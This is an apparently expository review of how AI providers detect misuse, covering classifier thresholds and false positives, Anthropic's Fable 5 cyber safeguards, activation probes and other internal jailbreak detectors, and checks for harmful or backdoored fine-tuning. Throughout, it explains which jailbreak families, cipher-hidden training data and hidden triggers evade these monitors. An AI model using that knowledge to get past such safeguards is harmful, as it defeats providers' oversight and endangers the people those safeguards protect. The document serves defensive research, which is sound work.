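In the earlier example, 2% of the 1,000 conversations were attacks, and most flags were mistakes. When attacks are much rarer, even a far more accurate classifier has the same problem. In a hypothetical million exchanges that include 100 attacks, a classifier with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would correctly flag about 95 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless exchanges.

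| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless exchanges | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The classifier catches nearly every attack, but attacks are so rare that fewer than 9% of its flags are correct. Raising the true-positive rate to 100% would add only five correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, less than a tenth of its original value.

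The 2026 system's rates lead to a similar result. Out of a million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the second stage, and the system would refuse about 500. If the million again included 100 attacks and the system refused them all, about 400 of the 500 refusals would still be mistakes. Nobody knows the true number of attacks in real traffic, so a refusal rate measured on it includes an unknown number of correct refusals and is not strictly a false-positive rate.

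A provider should therefore match its response to how reliable a flag is. Refusing one reply, or sending the request to a weaker model, does limited harm to a wrongly flagged user. Closing the account over one flag would mostly punish innocent people.

### Choosing a threshold when defenders and attackers ask the same things

In cybersecurity, it can be unclear which exchanges are harmless. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may want to fix them or exploit them, and the request can be the same in both cases. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with classifiers. These covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

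Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes, each with its own intended response.

| Class | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
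| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow |

The classes depend on how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders, not on what a particular user intends. Defenders regularly practise some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks these techniques because they could do great harm and often appear in real attacks. Penetration testers do much of the high-risk work with the target's permission, but a classifier cannot verify that permission, so Anthropic blocks the high-risk class for everyone on the general version.

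Finding a flaw is high-risk if no other widely available model can find it, and low-risk if many can. A request can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model, and the classifier will then need new training data even though the text of the request has not changed.

A classifier's scores are imprecise, so a threshold exactly on the boundary between low-risk and high-risk requests would let through every high-risk request that scored slightly too low. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold lower and blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. Most of the margin lies in the low-risk class, but some of it extends into benign use.

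A simple decision rule shows what determines the margin's width. Suppose the classifier's score is a reliable estimate of p, the probability that a request is one the provider wants to stop. Blocking is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of blocking a harmless request and M is the cost of missing a harmful one. If a miss is 99 times as costly as a mistaken block, the provider should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. A more capable model makes misses more costly, which lowers the threshold and widens the margin. Falling back to another model makes mistaken blocks less costly than outright refusals would be, which also favours a lower threshold.

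Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model and accepted more false positives to release the model's other abilities widely (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The margin also helps against jailbreaks. An attack that makes a request look only slightly less risky may get a reply that the classifier should have blocked, but the content is likely to come from the margin rather than the prohibited class.

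### What the margin costs users

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is not a false-positive rate, and it covers biology, chemistry and copying as well as cybersecurity. An average over all users is also a poor guide to how often the safeguards trigger for people who work in the affected fields. SC Media reported a complaint from Matt Suiche, a cybersecurity specialist, that even asking the model to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as benign, so that block was a mistake by its own classification.

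A provider can also widen the safety margin in response to a single attack. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws, which led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic considered the technique minor and judged that the replies fell inside the existing margin, since weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

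Better training can reduce one kind of classifier error without necessarily increasing the other, unlike a change of threshold. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Over several weeks, it then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing, with the largest benefits for everyday health questions and education. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no true-positive rates, so an outsider cannot tell whether the classifier became more accurate or mainly more permissive.

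The cyber safeguards changed again with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a probe that forwards anything related to cybersecurity and a trained classifier that helps decide what to block. Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most concerned about, and repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave more weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

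Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code for any user, but not in compiled programs, where the search is more often part of an attack. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable, but reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The classifier may have become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and allowing searches of source code, a common task, also removes many blocks. The safeguards still trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in cybersecurity.

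### Attacks spread over many exchanges

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can miss an attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations. Some participants in the 2025 bug bounty broke harmful tasks into such questions. Adjusting the classifier's threshold doesn't solve this problem if each question is harmless on its own.

A provider can look for attack patterns across an account's requests. Anthropic requires that all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability, including traffic from business customers, be kept for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests. The records can also help it identify false positives.

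Repeated flags are stronger evidence than a single one, because people trying to break a safeguard usually fail many times first. For this reason, when Cunningham and colleagues counted red-teaming queries, they included only users for whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of queries, because the others might have been using their free access for something else. The same rule would be less reliable on ordinary traffic. A penetration tester or a virologist could exceed 5% in a normal day's work, since a classifier that wrongly flags one of their requests will probably flag the next one for the same reason.

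## What can the model's internal activity reveal about an attempt?

A jailbreak can make a harmful request look like a story, a research question or a block of code. To answer it, the model still has to identify the underlying request, and some of that interpretation may appear in its activations. Several detectors that read a model's internal signals did well in their developers' tests but have done worse on real users' prompts, partly because developers set the thresholds using harmless prompts unlike the ones people actually send.

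### Why activations can show what the wording hides

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives the most direct evidence that a model's harmfulness and refusal signals have different effects. The researchers asked open chat models whether a request could cause harm, and changed the activations as the models answered. Shifting the activations along a "harmfulness" direction made the models answer yes about harmless requests, while shifting them along the refusal direction generally did not.

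Adversarial suffixes and ready-made jailbreak templates sometimes weakened only the refusal signal, while persuasive prompts could also change the harmfulness signal. Latent Guard, a detector built on the harmfulness signal, averages the activations of 100 harmful examples and those of 100 harmless ones, then checks which average a new prompt resembles more. Among persuasive prompts that had already worked as jailbreaks, it detected 42% to 75%, depending on the model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model that classifies text, detected 0% to 18%. Llama Guard did better on successful template jailbreaks of Qwen2-7B, detecting 91% compared with 54% for Latent Guard. Latent Guard made fewer mistakes on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, flagging at most 22% of them, compared with 16% to 50% for Llama Guard.

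Activations cannot contain information that is missing from the input, however. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) states this formally. If O is everything a monitor can observe, A is the activations computed from O, and Y is the correct label, then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

This means that A adds no information about Y once O is known. A perfect text classifier would therefore do at least as well as a perfect probe. Real text classifiers are limited by their size and training, so a probe on a large model can still be useful. But if a penetration tester and a thief have identical conversations with the model, the activations will be identical too, and a probe can't tell the two users apart.

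### How a linear probe works

A common form of linear probe scores each token's activations and averages the results:

p = σ(b + (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j at one layer of the model, and n is the number of tokens. The list w contains a weight for each activation in xⱼ, which sets how much that activation counts towards the score. The number b shifts all scores up or down, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

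To train the probe, a developer runs labelled prompts through the model, leaves the model's own weights unchanged and stores the activations. Training then adjusts w and b to minimise

−Σ [ℓᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − ℓᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where ℓᵢ is 1 if prompt i is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The penalty is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. Finally, the developer chooses a threshold using prompts that were not in the training data.

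As a made-up example, suppose each token has only two activations, and that w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A three-token prompt has activations (0.5, 1), (2, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5). Taking the dot product of each pair with w gives token scores of 0, 3.5 and 2.5, which average 2. Adding b gives 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag the prompt.

Suppose the user adds seven harmless tokens that each score 0. The average falls to 0.6 and the final score to 0.40, so the probe misses the prompt even though the harmful part is still there. Using the highest token score instead of the average would give 0.92 with or without the added tokens. But a long harmless prompt would then be more likely to contain a token with a misleadingly high score.

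### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Prompt length was a serious problem in practice. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data included short attacks, conversations that became malicious over several turns, and harmless security questions that resembled attacks. The researchers then tested the probes on kinds of input unlike the training data, including long prompts with a request placed before, after or among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

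For comparison, the researchers asked Gemini models to classify the same prompts. The table shows some of the results. The overall error is a weighted average in which a false positive on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Detector | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Overall error |
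|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading the text | 0.2% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |

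The linear probe missed nearly every long attack. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, did little better. The researchers then scored every run of ten tokens separately and used the highest score, which reduced the share of long attacks missed to 3.0%. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

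Taking a maximum can cause false positives. One linear probe that used the highest value of a running average missed only 1.7% of long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts and 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

The best probes came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash in overall error and cost more than 10,000 times less to run. The probe with short windows flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash did (6.7% compared with 14.1%), but it was clearly worse at detecting attacks that a model had rewritten as stories.

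On average, combining the two kinds of detector in a cascade, as Anthropic does, worked better than using either alone. The probe passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than sending all of them. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though most of the differences are within the margins of error.

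Google has put such probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They also tested the methods only on prompts, so the results do not show whether a probe could detect a harmful reply as the model writes it.

### Do probes recognise harm or familiar text?

Some of the failures on new kinds of input may occur because a probe learns features of its training datasets as well as features of attacks. Researchers often measure a probe's performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a linear classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training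 prompts. It fell to 0.912 when the test prompts came from datasets left out of training.

David and Fomin (2026), of the AI security vendor Zenity, used the same stricter test in *Prompted to Discriminate* on three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. The last two are newer than most models in this literature. They added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify it, then read the activations. This raised AUROC by 3.8 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 on Gemma, but only 0.6 on Qwen, which already scored close to the maximum.

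The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign" on Llama and Gemma, so the improvement in ranking came mainly from asking for a classification. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes recognise harmfulness itself, and they cite earlier research in which probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data had learned trigger words and instruction patterns.

### Gradients, refusal words and changes between layers

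Other detectors use different internal signals, and most need far fewer labelled examples than a trained probe. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on a given reply. It pairs the user's prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how the weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Different harmful prompts require similar changes in certain parts of the model.

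Xie and colleagues used only two harmful and two harmless prompts to choose which of Llama-2-7B's weights to examine. They divided the weights into about 2.5 million rows and columns, and kept those whose gradients were similar among the harmful prompts but different for the harmless ones. The detector's score is the average cosine similarity between a new prompt's gradients and the stored harmful ones. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, the detector found 66.7% of the toxic prompts, and 75.3% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. An early version of Llama Guard found 39.6%, with 74.4% of its flags correct. Unlike a linear probe, the detector needs an extra pass through the model to calculate gradients.

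*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's activations for signs that it is about to refuse. The method is designed for models that accept images as well as text. It uses a list of words that often appear in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". At each layer, it converts the activations at the last token into scores for every word in the model's vocabulary and measures how closely these scores match the refusal words. It then adds up the results over the layers where harmful and harmless examples differed most.

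On LLaVA, a model that accepts images, HiddenDetect's AUROC ranged from 0.846 to 0.997 across four datasets. But Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal and delayed it to later layers. The attacks most likely to get past the model's refusal may therefore be the hardest for this method to detect.

MTK, short for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, tracks how a prompt's representation changes between layers. It uses a reference set of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts but no jailbreaks. At each layer, it sorts these references by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt. It then records the average position of the k nearest harmless ones:

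r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ

Here mⱼ is the number of harmful references that are closer than the j-th nearest harmless one. With k = 3 and no harmful references closer than the three nearest harmless ones, r is 2. If four, five and six harmful references are closer than the first, second and third harmless ones, respectively, r is 7.

Repeating this at every layer gives a list of positions, which the paper calls a trajectory. Harmless prompts should stay near other harmless prompts throughout. Jailbreaks tend to be close to harmful prompts at some layers and harmless ones at others. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data, learns what harmless trajectories look like and gives a high score to any that differ. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports that MTK detected 95% of jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B at a false-positive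 rate of 5%, and flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words. The researchers set the threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions.

### Setting the threshold on real traffic

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such results would hold for real users. They ran MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe on four open models, with a filter for improbable text as a baseline. The attacks came from twelve published families and were not adapted to the detectors.

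To set a threshold, the researchers first chose α, the share of harmless prompts they were willing to flag. They then scored a set C of harmless prompts and used the (1 − α) quantile of the scores s(x) as the threshold τ:

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

With α = 5% and 200 prompts in C, about ten of those prompts score above the threshold. The false-positive rate on new prompts will be close to 5% only if their scores are distributed like those in C.

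With its threshold set on Dolly, MTK on Llama-2 wrongly flagged about 5% of other Dolly prompts. It flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat (118 of 500, where the 5% target allowed 25) and 20.0% from WildChat, another collection of real conversations. On ToxicChat, MTK exceeded the target for all four models, flagging 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts, and the linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%.

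The size of the calibration set did not explain the gap. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat, the false-positive rate was lower than with Dolly. The gap arose partly because MTK's reference set contains 300 Dolly prompts, which makes other Dolly prompts seem especially typical and lowers the threshold. Calibrating on Dolly therefore made the detector look more precise than it would be in use.

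MTK's original threshold would have flagged about a fifth of real users' harmless prompts. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat instead brought the false-positive rate on Llama-2 back to 5.4%, but it also reduced the average share of attacks detected from 96.5% to 57.0%.

### How a good average can hide a missed family

The 57.0% average combines very different results. The table shows how often MTK detected each family, with thresholds set on real users' prompts for a target false-positive rate of 5%.

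| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (templates with suffixes) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Translation into Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (templates improved by search) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| nanoGCG (suffixes found by search) | 42.9% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| DrAttack (requests split into parts) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
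| IJP (jailbreaks collected online) | 96.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 72.5% |
| JailJudge (mixed prompts) | 54.8% | 87.6% | 55.0% | 51.2% |
| PAIR (revised by another model) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| TAP (revised by another model) | 80.0% | 92.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Persuasion written by GPT-3.5 | 73.7% | 68.4% | 36.8% | 52.6% |
| Persuasion written by GPT-4 | 68.2% | 72.7% | 59.1% | 47.7% |
| Persuasion written by Llama-2 | 24.3% | 40.5% | 32.4% | 27.0% |
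| Average | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

Most rows are based on 500 prompts per model, but the persuasion rows have only 19 to 44, so small differences there mean little. On every model, MTK detected less than 15% of the prompts in at least one large family. The families it missed differed between models, so a test on one model would not have predicted which families it would miss on another.

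MTK detected few SAA attacks on either model, even though its AUROC for them was 0.942 on Llama-2 and 0.918 on Llama-3. This can happen when attack scores are concentrated in a narrow range. For example, if every attack in a family scores higher than 93% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 7%, the AUROC is 0.93. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts then catches none of the attacks, while one that flags slightly more than 7% catches them all. Similarly, on Llama-2, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

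The original SAA prompts all contained the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test with 850 different requests. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11.2% of these with the suffix and 93.5% without it, which shows that the suffix caused most of the misses. On three of the models, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references near them than ordinary harmless prompts did. MTK's score measures how unusual a trajectory is, which does not always match how harmful the request is.

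### Changing the reference prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether adding prompts similar to the missed SAA attacks to MTK's reference set would help it detect them. They replaced 200 of the 800 harmful references with such prompts, then set the threshold again. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. As a control, they replaced the same 200 references with ordinary harmful prompts, and detection of SAA stayed at 0.2%.

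The same change made MTK worse on Mistral. Detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. (The 43.8% is an average over three reference sets, while the 100% in the table comes from the set that MTK's developers released.) With the same test prompts, Mistral's detection rate for SAA could be anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on which reference set was randomly drawn. A score from a single reference set therefore doesn't reliably predict how the method will perform.

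### Results at a stricter threshold

Even a 5% false-positive rate would be too high for many products, because nearly all their traffic is harmless. The next table shows average detection across the twelve families with a target false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
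| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

The linear probe, the simplest of the four internal detectors, had the highest average on three models. The ranking is not fair, because the researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect to text-only models and GradSafe to every model except Llama-2. The filter for improbable text had a low average but caught every SAA prompt on three models, while the internal detectors missed almost all of them at this threshold. Running the filter alongside a probe could therefore catch some prompts the probe misses, though it would add its own false positives.

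All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 or early 2024, so the percentages may not apply to the much larger models now in use. The study also counts attack prompts whether or not they would have produced a harmful reply. The lesson about calibration applies more widely, because any detector's false-positive rate can change when its traffic differs from the prompts used to set the threshold.

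### When the model changes

The false-positive rate can also change when the provider updates the model, even if the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes on public models and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They applied the same probes and thresholds to updated versions of those models. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by at least half. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

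AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these comparisons. An update can raise the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together. This pushes many more harmless prompts over the threshold, but a provider that checked only AUROC would miss the change because the order of the scores stays the same.

Setting the threshold again on stored harmless prompts returned the false-positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of the study. This takes no new labels, because the provider already knows the stored prompts are harmless. The provider also needs labelled harmful prompts to measure how many attacks the probe still detects after the update.

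## How can a provider tell that a model has been fine-tuned out of its safety training?

To detect when a customer has fine-tuned a model out of its safety training, a provider can screen the data before training, monitor the training run, and examine the finished model before anyone uses it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tried several of these checks on the same models. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make eight models with published attacks and five with harmless data. An AI agent then audited each model 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. With its full set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

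The checks differ in the access they need, which determines who can use them.

| Check | When | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the examples | Before training | The training data |
| Monitoring gradients or drift | During training | Control of the training run |
| Testing on harmful requests | After training | Permission to send prompts to the model |
| Comparing activations | After training | The internals of both the original and the new model |
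| Comparing weights | After training | The weights of both models |
| Auditing agent | After training | The training data, and permission to send prompts to both models |

### Screening the training data

The simplest check is to run each training example through a classifier that flags harmful text. This can work when the harmful examples stand alone, but an attacker can also mix harmful and harmless material in one example. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed harmful questions and answers among school mathematics problems. Each example contained two to seven questions, only one of which was harmful. Two classifiers, Granite Guardian-3.0-8B and ShieldGemma-9B, blocked these examples far less often than they blocked the same harmful questions on their own. The experiment measured missed attacks but not false alarms.

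A classifier that labels each example as a whole can miss a short harmful passage in a long harmless text. Splitting the examples before screening them might help, as scoring short stretches of text helped Google DeepMind's probes handle long prompts.

Splitting does not help when the harm appears only across the whole dataset. All eight attacks in the study by Egler and colleagues got past content moderation of individual examples. In one type, the readable examples are harmless and the harmful ones are in a cipher that the model learns during the same training. A classifier that processes one example at a time receives either harmless text or text it cannot decode. One of these ciphers hides its message in ordinary-looking poetry. Another type uses obedience examples like those in the 2023 experiment, which contain nothing harmful but teach the model to obey under a particular system prompt.

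To find such patterns, the provider must examine many examples together. When the auditing agent could only browse the dataset, it detected 23.1% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. It could work out some ciphers and triggers from the examples, but it often missed small amounts of harmful data in a large harmless set. A summary of the entire dataset, compiled section by section by other models, helped the agent find an attack in which only 1% of the data was harmful.

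Some providers cannot inspect everything. Akram and colleagues point out that privacy rules or contracts may prevent it.

### Monitoring the training run

A provider that controls the training can check whether a customer's data are weakening the model's refusals. It can calculate the cosine similarity between the gradient from a batch of the customer's data and the gradient from its own examples of refusals. A negative result means that fitting the customer's data makes the model worse at refusing.

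Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SafeGrad* that this value was 0.02 when none of the customer's data were harmful, −0.05 when a quarter were, and −0.16 when all were. They used it to correct training by removing the part of g₁ that opposed g₂, so they did not need to set a threshold for flagging customers or measure false alarms. The difference between 0.02 and −0.05 is small, so a provider would have to know how much the value varies among harmless datasets before using it as a detector.

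Other methods also limit the damage without deciding whether a customer is an attacker. Goel and colleagues calculate a risk score s between 0 and 1 for each batch, using either a probe or a judge model. The score sets how strongly training penalises differences from the original model:

loss = (1 − β) × task error + β × difference from the original

β = βmin + (βmax − βmin) × s

The model trains almost normally on batches that look harmless and changes less on risky ones. After training on harmful data this way, five models had attack success rates between 1.7% and 9.1%, compared with about 97% after ordinary fine-tuning. An and colleagues make the adjustment for each token instead of each batch. They compare the predictions of a safe model with those of a deliberately unsafe one, and the model being trained learns little from tokens to which the unsafe model assigns a much higher probability.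 This suits data in which a single example contains both harmful and harmless text.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a detector that tracks drift in the model's activations. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they compared the model's activations under instructions to show it with those under instructions to do the opposite, which gave a direction d. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculated how far its average activations had moved along each direction:

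drift = (h now − h at the start) · d

where h is the list of average activations. A regression model turned the seven results into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and the detector flagged any version of the model with a prediction above 6%.

The researchers tested the detector on 468 versions saved during 36 training runs, using datasets not used to build it. Of these, 217 were misaligned by the 6% standard. The detector missed 1.8% of them and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the others. In 20 of the 24 runs that produced a misaligned model, it flagged the model no later than the point where the model's measured behaviour first counted as misaligned.

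The low false-positive rate may not hold for other kinds of harmless training. The 12 runs that stayed below the line all seem to have used lists of numbers, which changed the models very little. In a separate test with matched harmful and harmless data, the harmless data also caused substantial drift, though the pattern across the seven traits differed between the two. Nghiem and colleagues say a new model design or training method may require recalibration. Their detector targets emergent misalignment, which can occur without a loss of refusals, so these results do not show how well it would detect a model that had only stopped refusing.

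### Testing the finished model

A customer normally checks whether a fine-tuned model does its task well, but task performance is almost no guide to whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open model from Google, to classify the sentiment of short texts. They mixed different amounts of harmful data into the 1,000 training examples and compared ordinary fine-tuning with their corrected version of it.

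| Harmful share of the data | Task accuracy, ordinary | Unsafe replies, ordinary | Task accuracy, corrected | Unsafe replies, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.4% | 34.9% | 93.7% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 51.0% | 93.6% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 94.0% | 53.8% | 93.9% | 4.2% |

With 25% harmful data, the two models were almost equally accurate, but one gave unsafe replies to more than half of the harmful requests and the other to about one in 24. The accuracy test contains no requests that a model should refuse, so a model's score does not fall when it stops refusing.

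Sending the model harmful requests is a more direct test, and it requires only permission to use the model. However, when Egler and colleagues limited their agent to a standard set of 330 harmful requests, it detected 19.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Many of the attacked models refused these requests because they complied only when given the right cipher, system prompt or trigger.

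A test of the model's replies can also miss a small amount of harmful training. *CANARY* (2026) describes models trained on data with varying proportions of harmful medical advice. Even with a technique that amplified the effects of fine-tuning, a 30-prompt test detected no harmful replies until 7.5% of the training data were harmful. The test found none in models trained on harmless text or random tokens. More prompts would help, because a model that gives harmful replies 1% of the time has about a 74% chance of giving none in 30 attempts.

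The provider also has to separate the effect of harmful data from the effect of fine-tuning itself, since harmless training can weaken refusals too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by training models on 6,000 questions and answers and changing only the share of harmful answers. A provider could use a similar series to find the smallest share of harmful data that its own tests can detect.

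Hidden triggers are harder to detect because a backdoored model can behave normally on every prompt that lacks the trigger. A tester is very unlikely to guess an arbitrary string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Adding more ordinary harmful requests to the test would not help, because none of them would contain the trigger. A tester who can see the training data may find the trigger there and add it to the test prompts. Without the data, the tester has to look for signs of the backdoor inside the model.

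### Comparing activations

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original can reveal what it learned in fine-tuning, even if nobody knows what to ask it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) presents a method that needs both models' activations but no training data. The researchers ran 10,000 pieces of text unrelated to the fine-tuning through each model, averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, and converted these averages into related words. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding the averaged differences to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote made its replies resemble its training data.

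The researchers gave this information to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. The models had learned false facts, harmful advice, a secret word or a liking for cats. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, this agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. These results don't measure how well the agent could tell harmful fine-tuning from harmless, so they don't provide a detection or false-positive rate. The traces mostly disappeared when the training data included unrelated text, which many customers might add for legitimate reasons.

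### Comparing weights

The weights of the two models can be compared directly, without running any text through them. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, do this with a method called TRACE. They first fine-tune copies of the original model on harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks, and record how each kind of training changes the weights. They then describe the change ΔW in an unknown model as a mixture of two reference changes:

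ΔW ≈ a × harmful reference + b × harmless reference

score = a / (a + b)

The harmless reference is the average of the changes from refusals and ordinary tasks. Neither a nor b can be negative. A higher score means the unknown change looks more like the result of harmful training.

The researchers tested this on 760 fine-tuned versions of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The score rose with the share of harmful data, with correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. They also trained pairs of models on the same harmful requests, teaching one to answer them and the other to refuse. TRACE distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.988, which suggests it detects what the model learned to do and not just the presence of harmful requests. Across four kinds of test, its AUROC ranged from 0.911 to nearly 1, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for a version of *CANARY*'s method that reads activations. A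 provider would still have to choose a threshold and measure the false-positive rate on its customers' models.

TRACE needs reference models made from the same original model, but not many. Four to eight training runs of each kind gave nearly the same results as the full set of 16.

Weight differences can also help a provider catch a backdoor when someone uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use singular value decomposition, which breaks a change in weights into separate patterns ranked by strength:

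ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For each pattern, v is the internal input the change responds to, u is the direction it adds to the activations, and σ is its strength. The WeightWatch method measures how closely the activations match each of the strongest u directions during normal use. It flags a prompt if any match falls outside the range seen so far.

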